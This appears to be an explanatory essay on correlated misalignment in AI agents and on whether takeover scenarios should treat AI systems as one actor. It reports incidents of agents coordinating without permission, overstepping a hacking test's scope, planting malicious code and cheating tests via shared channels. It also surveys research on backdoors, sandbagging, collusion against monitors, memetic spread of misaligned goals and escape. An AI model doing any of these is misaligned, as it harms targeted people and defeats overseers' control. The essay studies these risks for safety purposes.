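Agents from another developer also coordinated without permission that July. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing them with a hacking challenge on a simulated network. They had access to the public internet, and AISI had turned off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The agent also left instructions for using accounts and files it had created, which later agents found and used.

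iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that an agent running on Mythos 5 deliberately made its account details public so that other runs could use them. It had no direct channel to those runs, so it had to choose a place where they were likely to look, a kind of focal point.

The most serious incident involved little cooperation. One Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm and says most of the unsanctioned actions came from this line of activity.

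AISI's test included seven models, so it allows a rough comparison between lineages. Agents went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count for Mythos 5. This suggests that the model mattered, but 34 of the Mythos 5 runs stayed within bounds. Some runs also had misleading instructions that made the challenge seem impossible by permitted means, although agents also misbehaved in runs without this fault.

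Different models could also cooperate with or exploit each other. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a GitHub account that another AI agent had created. If the account belonged to a Mythos 5 agent, a rival developer's model with different weights took over that agent's resources.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often used poor arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results. Both copies of one model and unrelated models may therefore make the same excuses for joining an attack.

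### Why did the agents help one another?

Shared weights can explain why agents understood short messages, repeatedly built similar channels and quickly took up one another's methods. But shared weights alone are not enough for cooperation, because the copies in Anthropic's experiment also shared weights and fought. Identical weights were not essential either, since GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined a channel that the internal model dominated. Both models came from OpenAI, however, so a model from another company might not have fitted in as easily.

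Whether the agents shared a problem explains much of the contrast between the two cases. In ExploitGym, one agent could pass without stopping another, and a single trick might have helped them all. Each agent's goal may have been indexical ("that I pass"), but they had a common interest. The agents in Anthropic's experiment had to divide something that could have only one final form. A shared problem does not explain, however, why agents gave help that could no longer benefit them.

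Training may explain this. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but METR did not investigate this. Such training could teach a model to accept assignments from other agents and to value the success of a joint project. Meinke argues that current training often rewards cooperation between instances, which would also encourage such behavior. The agents did more than training on shared tasks requires, because they helped others whose tasks were entirely different from their own. But they usually spoke of "peers" and "the collective", so they may have treated the others as teammates rather than as parts of themselves.

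Agents also influenced one another. After one agent confirmed that the method worked, the share of agents on the channel taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. One agent justified continuing by saying that its task was impossible and that there were "peers doing it". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that agents became more capable by using exploits that others had posted. The channel also gave each newcomer thousands of messages in which agents like itself were already cheating. If a model's context shapes the persona it adopts, reading these messages could have made separate copies more alike than their original instructions did.

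These explanations probably reinforced one another, but we can't tell from the incident how much each contributed, because it included no unrelated models on the same channel and no copies with solvable tasks for comparison. METR searched for transcripts that mentioned the channel and found 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from the public model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 10% of these transcripts but only about half that share of the agents in the attack, so its agents may have joined less readily. But the figures are approximate, and the two models' agents may have started at different times or had different budgets. Anthropic's experiment isn't a proper comparison either, because it used other models and far fewer agents.

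A better experiment would put agents in a sealed environment with a similar channel and vary one thing at a time. Some groups would be copies of one model, and others would mix models from different developers. In half the groups of each kind, one agent's discovery would help everyone, and in the other half it would help only that agent. The researchers could also vary whether newcomers saw earlier messages about cheating. If mixed groups cooperated as readily as copies under the same conditions, shared weights would have contributed little to the cooperation.

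## How does correlated misalignment differ from independent misalignment?

Related AI systems can go wrong together, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, or one at a time for unrelated reasons. The average number of misaligned systems may be the same either way, but the chance that most are misaligned at once is very different.

### Ten systems

Suppose a company runs ten AI systems, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one system is misaligned is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. The probability that six or more are misaligned is

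Σ<sub>k=6…10</sub> C(10, *k*) × 0.1<sup>k</sup> × 0.9<sup>10−k</sup> ≈ 0.015%

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* systems out of ten. If the ten are fully correlated instead, there is a 10% chance that all of them are misaligned and a 90% chance that none are. The table also shows a mixture, in which a coin toss decides whether the systems are independent or fully correlated.

| | Independent | Half and half | Fully correlated |
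|---|---|---|---|
| Average number misaligned | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none are misaligned | 35% | 62% | 90% |
| Chance that at least one is | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| Chance that six or more are | 0.015% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that a second system is, if the first is | 10% | 55% | 100% |

Correlation makes it more likely that either all or none of the systems are misaligned. Whether this makes the company safer depends on how many misaligned systems it takes to do serious harm. If one is enough, the risk is 6.5 times as high with independent systems as with fully correlated ones. If it takes six, the risk is nearly 700 times as high with fully correlated systems.

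Correlation also affects what the company should do when it catches a misaligned system. If the systems are independent, it can replace that one and keep using the rest. In the half-and-half case, each of the other nine is now more likely than not to be misaligned too.

Failures of real agents tend to coincide. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often two agents both broke the rules set for a task. When both agents ran on the same model and the first handed work to the second, the odds that one failed were 784 times as high if the other had failed. For agents from different vendors that worked separately, the odds were still 18.5 times as high. But some tasks may have been hard for any agent, and an agent can break a rule without having a misaligned goal.

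A developer that overlooks correlation may also be too confident that its model is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a developer that relies on AI agents' research to judge whether its next model is scheming. The agents may share weights, training data or a reward model, and their papers may all depend on one mistaken theory. Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of missing a scheming model. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it 0.03% of the time. If there is a 5% chance that a shared error makes all five miss it, they all miss it about 5% of the time, even if each study's chance of missing it is still 20%.

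Safety techniques can share weaknesses too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven techniques across seven ways they might fail, because several layers of protection add little if the same problem defeats them all. Developers use many of the same techniques, so even models without a common ancestor could become misaligned together.

### Whether, what and when

Systems can be correlated in whether they are misaligned, what they aim at, and when they act. To see how much the last two matter, suppose all ten of the company's systems are misaligned. A bloc needs at least six systems that aim at the same outcome and act on the same day. There are ten possible outcomes and ten possible days, all equally likely.

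| Goals | Days | Chance that six or more match on both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 1 in 49 million |
| Identical | Independent | 1 in 680 |
| Independent | Identical | 1 in 680 |
| Identical | Identical | Certain |

Every row has ten misaligned systems, yet the chance of a bloc ranges from almost zero to certainty. Correlation in whether systems are misaligned affects how many could join a bloc, but they form one only if they share goals and act at the same time. The example leaves out messages, which could help systems agree on a day, and deals, which could help them cooperate despite different goals. It also assumes that the goals are impersonal.

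The timing of failures can do harm even when the systems don't share goals. If ten systems fail on the same morning, each pursuing its own goal, the people responsible may be unable to deal with them all.

The post *Would we see it coming* describes one way the timing of misaligned behavior could become correlated. It draws on Timur Kuran's account of preference falsification, in which people hide their real views until they think it is safe to reveal them. AI systems might similarly hide their misalignment until one acts openly and others follow.

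Suppose each of the ten systems acts once it has seen a certain number of others act, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The system with a threshold of 0 acts first, which prompts the system with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have acted. If the second system's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first would act, even though an observer could hardly have told the two groups apart beforehand.

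According to the post, systems stay quiet partly because they are uncertain about one another. Exact copies with the same instructions should be less uncertain, since each could infer the others' dispositions from its own.

### Hubinger's argument

In 2020 Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems would probably be either all aligned or all misaligned. His reasons were largely economic. Training an advanced system would cost far more than running it, so its developer would run many copies and fine-tune them for different jobs. Most other organisations would buy or license the system. A government that distrusted foreign AI might train its own, but it would probably copy a method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be so expensive.

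Hubinger also expected the first advanced system to help build its successors or serve as their starting point, so they would tend to inherit its alignment or misalignment. He thought that by the time less cautious developers had the resources to try something different, their systems would be too far behind to pose an existential risk.

If this is right, aligned AIs are unlikely to compete with misaligned ones, because the two would rarely exist at the same time. Hubinger also thought such similar systems would coordinate easily. Deceptively aligned systems, which behave well only until they can safely stop, could wait and then all defect at once, so people would probably get no early warning of the deception. The outcome would therefore depend almost entirely on whether the first advanced system was aligned.

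### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked how the systems would be similar. He expected developers to use similar algorithms but different fine-tuning data, and thought alignment would depend heavily on fine-tuning. He still expected most systems to be similarly aligned, but only because people would work to align them.

Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly changes which task it does rather than its aims. He acknowledged that this assumes the system has a fairly coherent objective of its own, and said he was quite uncertain about it.

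Later experiments support Shah's view for existing systems. The work on emergent misalignment showed that two fine-tunes of one model can differ in alignment. The size of the effect also varies between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured how much fine-tuning increased each model's misalignment, as a share of the maximum possible increase. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average was only 0.001.

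Some evidence also supports Hubinger's view that unwanted traits persist. Some backdoors survive safety training, and *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* reports that an agent's tendency to delete files can pass to a student model. But neither a backdoor nor a tendency to delete files is the kind of coherent objective Hubinger had in mind.

Shah also asked why misaligned systems would have the same goals. Hubinger answered that copies share their goals and that fine-tuning would mostly preserve them. A deceptive system that helped build its successor could also give the successor its own goals. Similar training also tends to produce similar substitutes for the goal that developers intended, because it favours those that are easiest to learn. This last argument would apply even to models that rival developers trained from scratch.

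Shah pointed out that people are built very similarly and still fail to reach agreements. Even identical systems could conflict if their preferences were indexical, meaning defined relative to whoever holds them. Hubinger expected AIs to have some indexical preferences, if only because they would serve users with competing interests, but thought copies could still cooperate effectively. Anthropic's experiment with three copies and three programming languages partly supports both views. The copies sabotaged one another, as Shah would have predicted, but those running on newer models usually reached a settlement.

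### Would there be a warning?

Shah thought that Hubinger's argument about warnings hid a discontinuity. AI systems as a group would have to go from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated betrayal without a mistake. Shah listed several ways in which a warning could come sooner:

- An AI too incompetent to have clear aims does something bad, which shows what a more capable one might do.
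- A misaligned AI attempts a deception and gets caught.
- A misaligned AI that faces replacement acts before it is ready.
- A person exposes a misaligned AI.
- Another AI exposes it.

Shah thought that similarity between systems makes only the last of these less likely. Hubinger disagreed about two others, arguing that a coordinated defection would be less likely to be botched, and that a system facing replacement would have less reason to rush if its successor was likely to have similar goals.

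A third participant compared deceptive systems to a mutinous crew. The crew's strength may grow gradually, but sensible sailors keep quiet until they can take the ship, so the captain gets no warning. Shah accepted that people might never see a failed takeover before a successful one, but he still expected smaller deceptions first, such as an AI tricking a chief executive into handing over a company's money.

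Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "warning". Shah counted the discovery of a deceptive model in a laboratory, whereas Hubinger counted only obvious harm by a model in real use.

The incidents of 2026 are closer to what Shah expected. Agents from two developers broke rules and targeted real organisations long before they could have taken over anything. The copies also did not all misbehave together, since most Mythos 5 runs in AISI's test stayed within bounds. But Hubinger's claim was about systems that hide a lasting aim until they can win. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to pass a test, without waiting for a better moment. Systems that did wait would leave few traces, so these incidents are little evidence of whether any exist.

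### Misalignment that begins in the context

Hubinger was mainly concerned with goals that a system keeps from one context to the next. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that many instances can become misaligned together without such goals. Each starts a task without a misaligned aim and picks one up from its context. Whatever causes this in one instance is likely to cause it in others, so a large group may suddenly become misaligned.

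Anderson describes two ways this could happen. In one, ideas spread from agent to agent, as they did on the message board that OpenAI's agents used. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) interprets that incident as a kind of cultural evolution, in which agents passed on a mistaken belief about the scoring along with useful techniques. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues also warn in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) that social influence among agents may override the alignment of individual models.

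The other way requires no contact between agents. Many of them may read the same codebase or popular website, and something in it, such as a backdoor's trigger, could make them all misaligned. Suppose such a cue reaches all three thousand of the software company's programming agents on one day in a hundred and makes a quarter of them misbehave. That averages 7.5 misbehaving agents a day. If agents misbehaved independently at the same average rate, the company would almost never see more than 20 in a day. With the cue, it might see none for months and then 750 in one day.

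These failures happen at the same time, but the agents don't necessarily share a goal. If the cue makes each agent cheat on its own task, the 750 agents are not a bloc. They could become one if the cue also gave them an outcome to work toward together, even if none of them still wanted it the next day.

Anderson points out that a model that shows no consistent hidden goal could still turn suddenly, although developers sometimes argue that such a model is safe. He recommends using a different model as a monitor, ideally from a different family, because a cue that affects the agents could also affect a closely related monitor.

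### Experiments on spread between agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, McNair Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on. Six agents worked on a shared coding project, and the researchers gave one of them an ideology and a drive to spread it. They had developed these instructions by trial and error, keeping the versions that spread best. Another agent counted as a convert only if, at the end, its memory file clearly promoted the ideology.

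Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Even among the Gemini agents, truly harmful actions were rare.

In another experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in their files. This time the ideas included instructions to carry out some action. Agents passed an idea on in 55% of attempts if they had saved it in the file that held their core instructions, and in 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. An idea tends to keep spreading if each carrier meets more than 1/*p* other agents, where *p* is the chance of passing it on in one attempt. That is about two agents at 55% and six at 17%.

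Shared lineage affects this threshold because some models resist such ideas much better than others. If half the agents a carrier meets run on a resistant model, the carrier has to meet twice as many agents for the idea to keep spreading. A population of copies has no resistant minority to slow an idea, though the whole population may be resistant.

A brief warning in the agents' instructions almost entirely stopped the spread, even when the researchers tried to develop ideas to overcome it. Warned agents often persuaded carriers to abandon the idea. The ideas also did not spread through an imitation social network for agents, except when the researchers added ordinary malware. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

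Agents can also pass on a bias without mentioning it. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, arranged six agents in a chain, all running on the same small Qwen model. They told the first agent to favour a three-digit number that the model associated with an animal, and to share that preference. They discarded the few conversations that named the animal. When the animal was a lion, the first agent later named it about 20 times as often as after conversations about random numbers, and the last agent named it about twice as often. The effect was still statistically significant at the end of the chain for only three of the ten animals.

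The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. The researchers compared numbers chosen to make a model more truthful with numbers chosen to make it less truthful, and accuracy differed by an average of 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. An openly misaligned instruction lowered accuracy by about 15 points. The associations between numbers and animals are specific to each model, so this kind of spread depends more on shared lineage than spread by persuasion does.

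Anderson takes the work on mind viruses as evidence that open persuasion is currently easy to prevent, but adds that it may be hard to simulate the ideas that would arise among real agents. He expects hidden associations to be much harder to filter. He considers correlated failures of this kind less dangerous than coordinated schemers, but thinks that AI developers still underestimate them. They may be less dangerous partly because an aim that comes from the context usually disappears with it.

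### When a temporary aim lasts

An aim can outlive its context if an agent writes it down. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* warns that an AI that schemes only occasionally could start scheming consistently through its long-term memory. Anderson adds that ambitious goals may spread best, because agents that hold them need more help. He also expects that groups that survive removal attempts will tend to have the most persistent goals. He calls part of this speculative, and OpenAI's agents kept to the modest goal of passing their test.

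*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay et al., 2026) tested whether an agent could pass a misaligned goal to a later one through its notes. The study used 11 models and 20 scenarios, such as one in which an agent's goal was to delete a team's only copy of its manuals, but it lacked permission. A second agent with ordinary instructions later received an unrelated task, the necessary permission and the first agent's notes. The second agent carried out the misaligned goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated that goal, and in 18% when they described only what the first agent cared about.

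Defences worked less well here than against mind viruses. In one comparison, having an AI system check the notes reduced how often the second agent carried out the goal from 71% to 34%. When the researchers removed the memory tool, many agents saved the goal in ordinary files instead, and 11% of runs still succeeded. Some goals survived 100 sessions of unrelated work. But Das and colleagues created the misalignment through instructions, so these rates show how well a goal can last once an agent has it, not how often agents would acquire one on their own.

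Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* largely agrees with Anthropic that Mythos cannot yet spread misalignment without someone noticing fairly quickly, because it is not good enough at long, stealthy plans. The post expects this limit to disappear soon. Developers could then no longer infer from pre-release tests that a model's instances will remain free of a consistent misaligned goal.

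## Should takeover scenarios treat AI systems as one actor?

In AI safety, a takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control of the world against people's wishes. Writers often refer to the AI side of a takeover in the singular, even when it consists of millions of instances. This is reasonable only if the instances would act together, and the best-known scenarios give different reasons to think they would.

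### One model, many copies

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) imagines a company called Magma that trains a single general-purpose model, Alex, by rewarding it for good results on a wide range of tasks. Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to do scientific research. The copies design better chips and make their own software more efficient, so Magma can run still more of them. Soon its data centre holds what Cotra calls an "Alex civilization", which people can judge only by crude signs such as rising profits.

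Cotra's argument relies on the circumstances the copies share as well as on their identical weights. If Alex seeks reward, the copies would have a common interest in seizing the data centre, because whoever controls it can record the highest possible reward for every copy. This holds even if each copy cares only about its own reward. For the case where Alex has other motives, Cotra compares the copies to an alien species under human control. Whatever they want, they would probably get more of it if people could no longer retrain or delete them. Unrelated models would be in the same position, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on shared lineage.

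Cotra calls the story simplified and says she mainly expects advanced AI to develop differently, with different models specialising and dividing the work. She thinks a more realistic story would reach the same conclusion unless it changed one of her three assumptions: that companies race ahead, that this kind of training keeps working, and that companies take only basic precautions. But if Alex were five models from five companies, she would also have to explain why they would side with one another.

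Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) also starts with one model. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model named Sable. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a document about a video version of the story, Sable reasons in raw numerical vectors rather than ordinary language, which today's leading models do not do. If instances could exchange such vectors, people would struggle to read their messages. Sable's instances are unified because they have identical weights, and reasoning in vectors could help keep them unified.

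Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, explicitly assumes that AI systems would act together. He asks readers to suppose that people keep building AI systems that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", and considers only whether the AIs would win. In a footnote, he suggests they could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to one another, but says he does not go into detail.

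Karnofsky's case depends on how many copies of an AI system could run at once. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10<sup>30</sup> computing operations and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The computation used for training could run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 317 million years, or it could run about 317 million copies for one year. That number of copies is equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion.

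Those copies would have identical weights, but Karnofsky also responds to readers who think a balance of power between the AIs of many companies and governments would keep people safe. He replies that if AIs everywhere have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them, then "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." This follows from his assumption, but he doesn't explain here why models from rival developers would coordinate.

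### Many models that fail together

Christiano's *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* starts with a world with many kinds of AI. They run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and do most of the monitoring of other AIs. If one misbehaves, the others oppose it or alert people. The danger comes when all the most advanced systems have the same flaw because developers trained them in similar ways.

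As long as a takeover is impossible, every flawed system does best to behave well. Once the systems could succeed by acting together, each does best to join a takeover if it expects the others to, and to keep behaving well otherwise. Either outcome can be stable: the systems behave because each expects the rest to crush a rebellion, or people have already lost control and no system has anything to fear from the rest.

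Christiano suggests several ways the world could move from the first outcome to the second. A war could make it harder for people to notice trouble and respond. Strange behaviour by a few systems could convince other systems that people are losing control, or systems could tell one another that it is time to act. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer systems it would take to start one.

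The systems in this account do not need the same goal. Some might join the takeover only to take control of their own rewards. They act together because similar training gives them the same flaw and because the opportunity appears to all of them at once. Christiano puts the likelihood of outcomes like these in the tens of percent and does not call them very likely.

### A collective that makes deals

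In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the fictional company OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model named Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. The company's employees begin to call the whole collective "Agent-4". Individual copies don't mind being shut down, because it happens constantly in their work, but the collective tries to preserve itself and expand its influence, much as companies do.

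The scenario gives a reason for this unity besides identical weights. OpenBrain trains Agent-4 by having giant virtual corporations of copies complete long and difficult projects, so training rewards the group's success. Agent-2, an earlier model, lacks this advantage, and large organisations of its copies don't work very well.

Agent-4 plans to build a successor whose goal is to make the world safe for the Agent-4 collective. In the ending where OpenBrain does not slow down, the American and Chinese AIs later negotiate a compromise. They create Consensus-1, a system that takes on both sides' goals and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. The unified AI side at the end therefore comes from a bargain between two AIs with their own aims.

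*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a follow-up scenario, describes such a bargain in more detail. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. In China it meets Deep-1, another misaligned model. Each expects to be powerless against the United States on its own, so they merge into one organisation with hundreds of thousands of instances of both models. Neither can seize power without the other, which gives both a reason to keep the deal.

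Deep-1 is a fine-tune of Agent-2, which Chinese hackers had stolen earlier, and OpenBrain made Agent-3 from the same model. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3. If that is also true in the follow-up, Deep-1 and Agent-4 both descend from Agent-2. But the follow-up attaches no importance to this shared lineage. Deep-1 is wary of Agent-4 when they meet, and the follow-up explains their alliance entirely by what each side can gain.

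An aligned American model, Elara-3, opposes Agent-4 and Deep-1's successor. The two estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, so they settle. Deep-1's successor gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Even an alliance that controls weapons in several countries stops short of a complete takeover because one powerful model will not join it.

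### Drexler on services and collusion

K. Eric Drexler questioned the idea of a single AI agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a limited task and a limited budget of time and computing power. One service might translate documents while another designs circuits. People could combine them to do work beyond any human team, including developing better services, without building an agent that pursues its own long-term goals.

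In his 2022 essay *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion*, Drexler also argued that people could use highly capable systems to check one another without making collusion likely. A conspiracy to deceive people succeeds only if every system that could expose it keeps quiet. Developers can make collusion harder by giving the systems different training, knowledge and roles, limiting their memory and communication, and rewarding them for finding faults in one another's work.

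Diversity among reviewers makes it more likely that at least one will report a conspiracy. Suppose each of ten reviewers would keep quiet 80% of the time. If they decide independently, all ten keep quiet only 11% of the time, compared with 80% if they are copies that always make the same choice.

Yudkowsky made the most direct opposing argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), claiming that sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single agent even if people tried to play them against one another. Twenty superintelligences with different goals might reach agreements by reasoning reliably about one another's code. People could not reason about the code this way, so the twenty AIs would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

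This reply is much stronger for distant superintelligences than for the earlier systems Drexler would use. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could not reliably tell who had written a message, and they spent days acting on a shared mistake about how their test worked. Systems with such limits would have trouble verifying a secret agreement with an unfamiliar model. But the same incident shows how easily developers can fail to meet Drexler's conditions, since nearly all the agents ran on one model, faced the same problem and found a way to communicate.

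The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised another objection, an economic one, in 2019 when he questioned whether a collection of limited services would stay competitive with general agents. Events have partly supported him. Developers now sell general models and let customers assign them limited tasks, so one company's translation service and another's code checker may run on the same weights. The tasks are as limited as Drexler expected, but the systems doing them are much less diverse.

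### Grace on how much AI labour would work together

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, reviewed the standard case for AI risk in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). The last step of that case is that a set of superhuman AIs with bad goals, on the scale likely to occur, could take control of the future. Grace objected that humans are powerful mainly because they work in groups, trust one another, and build on tools and knowledge from earlier generations, rather than because of individual intelligence. An AI cleverer than any person would not automatically have these advantages.

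Grace says that how much new mental work AIs with bad goals could do is an empirical question that the standard argument does not answer. People with good non-agentic tools might remain competitive with AI agents, and might refuse to trust agents whose aims differ from their own. Many goals would not make an attempt to take over the world worthwhile.

Grace also compared AIs to corporations, which can do far more than any one person and whose goals are not exactly those of humanity. She reasoned that if this were enough to cause a catastrophe, corporations should already have caused one, so the argument for AI risk may prove too much.

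Karnofsky's estimate, published a few months before Grace's essay, is the best answer to her question about quantity. Hundreds of millions of skilled AI workers who can earn money and buy more hardware could soon rival human organisations in size. They would also inherit human knowledge from their training data, so they would not have to rebuild civilisation from the beginning. But Grace's objection also concerns how much of their work would serve the same end, and Karnofsky does not answer that part because he assumes the AIs would coordinate.

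The comparison with corporations also has limits. A corporation's people can refuse to take part in a crime or report it. Nobody can count on AI copies to do the same, and METR found no agent in the Hugging Face attack that alerted a person. *AI 2027* draws the opposite lesson from corporations, using them to explain why a collective might protect itself even if its members do not protect themselves. Both uses are plausible, since an organisation can stay together for its own benefit without wanting to conquer everyone else.

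### Barnett and Shah on conflicts among AIs

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, expects AIs to have conflicts with one another as people do. Future wars would then be more likely to be fought between AIs, with people on both sides, than between all AIs and all people. Barnett thinks "misaligned" often just means that two agents have different values. Millions of people with different values live peacefully under the laws of a single country. In his view, wars usually start when the institutions that keep the peace break down, so AIs with different interests could live peacefully alongside people if those institutions held.

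Yudkowsky's example of twenty superintelligences suggests in reply that AIs might keep the peace through their own institutions and leave people out. The AI Futures Project's scenario shows how this could happen even when people are divided in the way Barnett expects. Russia, Iran and other countries host Agent-4, while the United States relies on Elara-3. The AIs then design Consensus-1 to enforce a treaty on AI development, along with a secret agreement to divide space. Most world leaders know only about the treaty and, according to the scenario, are too easily tricked to extract credible commitments from the AIs.

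A shared institution would therefore protect people only if AIs had some reason to keep them as members. People might give them one if they controlled the supply of chips or could check what the institution was doing. In the scenario, people depend on AIs for both technical advice and verification, so they have little bargaining power except the threat of war.

Rohin Shah objects that people are also built alike and still fail to cooperate. Christiano's account offers a reply, because it doesn't require systems to negotiate or like one another. Each system only has to expect that enough others will act. But the outcome then depends on those expectations, and systems that are alike in most respects may still be unsure whether the others are ready to act.

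### How concentrated is actual use?

Today's AI deployments are more varied than those in the Magma and Galvanic scenarios. Several developers sell leading models, and customers use new and old versions at the same time. A bank's agent and a hospital's agent may share weights but have different instructions, owners and access to other systems. As Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages showed, incompatible instructions can be enough to make copies of the same model work against each other.

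Yet a few developers supply the models for most of this use. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on access to language models. OpenAI received 27% and Google 21%, which left 12% for everyone else. Two dollars of this spending picked at random would have gone to the same developer about 28% of the time. If each developer's customers had split their spending equally among three of its models, the two dollars would have paid for the same model only about 9% of the time.

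These figures may exaggerate the differences between systems. A developer's models are often related, and distillation and shared web text can pass tendencies from one developer's models to another's. Menlo's estimate also leaves out consumer chatbots and the developers' own use of their models. Leaving out developers' own use matters most for *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, where the takeover begins inside a company's research programme and one model does nearly all the work. In that scenario, only 13% of the world's AI computing power serves outside users.

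Variety among AI systems could also shrink just as the risk grows. The same scenario begins with three leading American developers only a month apart. In October two of them merge and adopt Elara-3 as their main model, and the next month the US government transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to the merged company. Reliance on one model replaces competition among three, largely because people are trying to make AI safer and overtake China, which has just taken the lead.

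Having more developers might not make a takeover less likely. Unless their failures are fully correlated, adding developers makes it less likely that every leading model is misaligned but more likely that at least one is.

Having more developers helps if one aligned model can hold off a misaligned one. The AI Futures Project gives reasons why either side might win. An aligned model can tell the truth about itself and gain people's support. A misaligned one can break laws and act without permission, and it has an advantage wherever attack is easier than defence, perhaps in biology or hacking.

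### How much unity is enough?

A takeover would not require every AI system to take part. Christiano limits his argument to the most sophisticated systems that developers have produced in a certain way. This group could include models from one developer or several, depending on how far ahead the leading developer is and how much power the AIs need to take over.

Suppose AI capacity is divided in the same proportions as spending in Menlo's estimate. If a takeover needs 20% of it, the models of any one of the three largest developers would be enough. If it needs 40%, the largest developer's models could supply it alone, or the other two developers' models could supply it together. If it needs 80%, models from all three would have to take part. The required share therefore affects how many developers' models would have to cooperate. Spending is a poor measure of power, though, since a small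 number of agents in a power grid or an army might matter more than millions that answer customers' questions.

If one developer had a large technical lead, copies of its AI could be able to take over without help from other developers' systems. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of progress in AI methods each week. At that pace, a two-month lead would amount to almost nine years of progress, though the actual gap would be smaller because the rival's AIs speed up its research too. Still, the assumption of one actor is much more plausible when progress is this fast than when several companies stay nearly level for years.

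Even AI systems from one developer's lineage may not act together. In AI 2027, Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3, but Agent-3 helps expose it. Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when researchers add random noise to it, which suggests that Agent-4 had been doing the work badly on purpose. OpenBrain's safety researchers take this and other evidence to the company's oversight committee. Agent-3 is a useful monitor in this scenario, but its warning is not conclusive enough to stop the committee from voting 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

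If many systems act at the same time, people might also lose control to AIs with no shared goal. One system might disable a data centre's controls to secure its own reward while another interferes with a power grid for unrelated reasons. Each would make it harder for people to deal with the other. The AIs would not necessarily cooperate afterwards, but people might not regain control even if the AIs fought over what was left.

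Such a failure might give an early warning if the systems' goals were short-term. Christiano says that an AI that wants only to control a computer for 30 seconds would probably try it as soon as it could, and people could learn from the result. He worries that if developers then train systems not to make small attempts, the systems may learn that only a very large attempt is worthwhile. Cotra expects the same kind of training to make a misaligned model more patient.

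Karnofsky also describes a case where very little unity is needed at first. If people kept human-level AI to a tiny part of the world's computing power, a single AI that escaped could copy itself onto other servers, where few other AIs would compete for space, and then earn money to rent more. Even 1% of the hundreds of millions of copies in his earlier estimate would outnumber the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. The escaped AI would also choose its copies' instructions and notes, so it could give them a common plan and a way to recognise one another. They would be much closer to a single actor than copies doing different jobs for thousands of customers.
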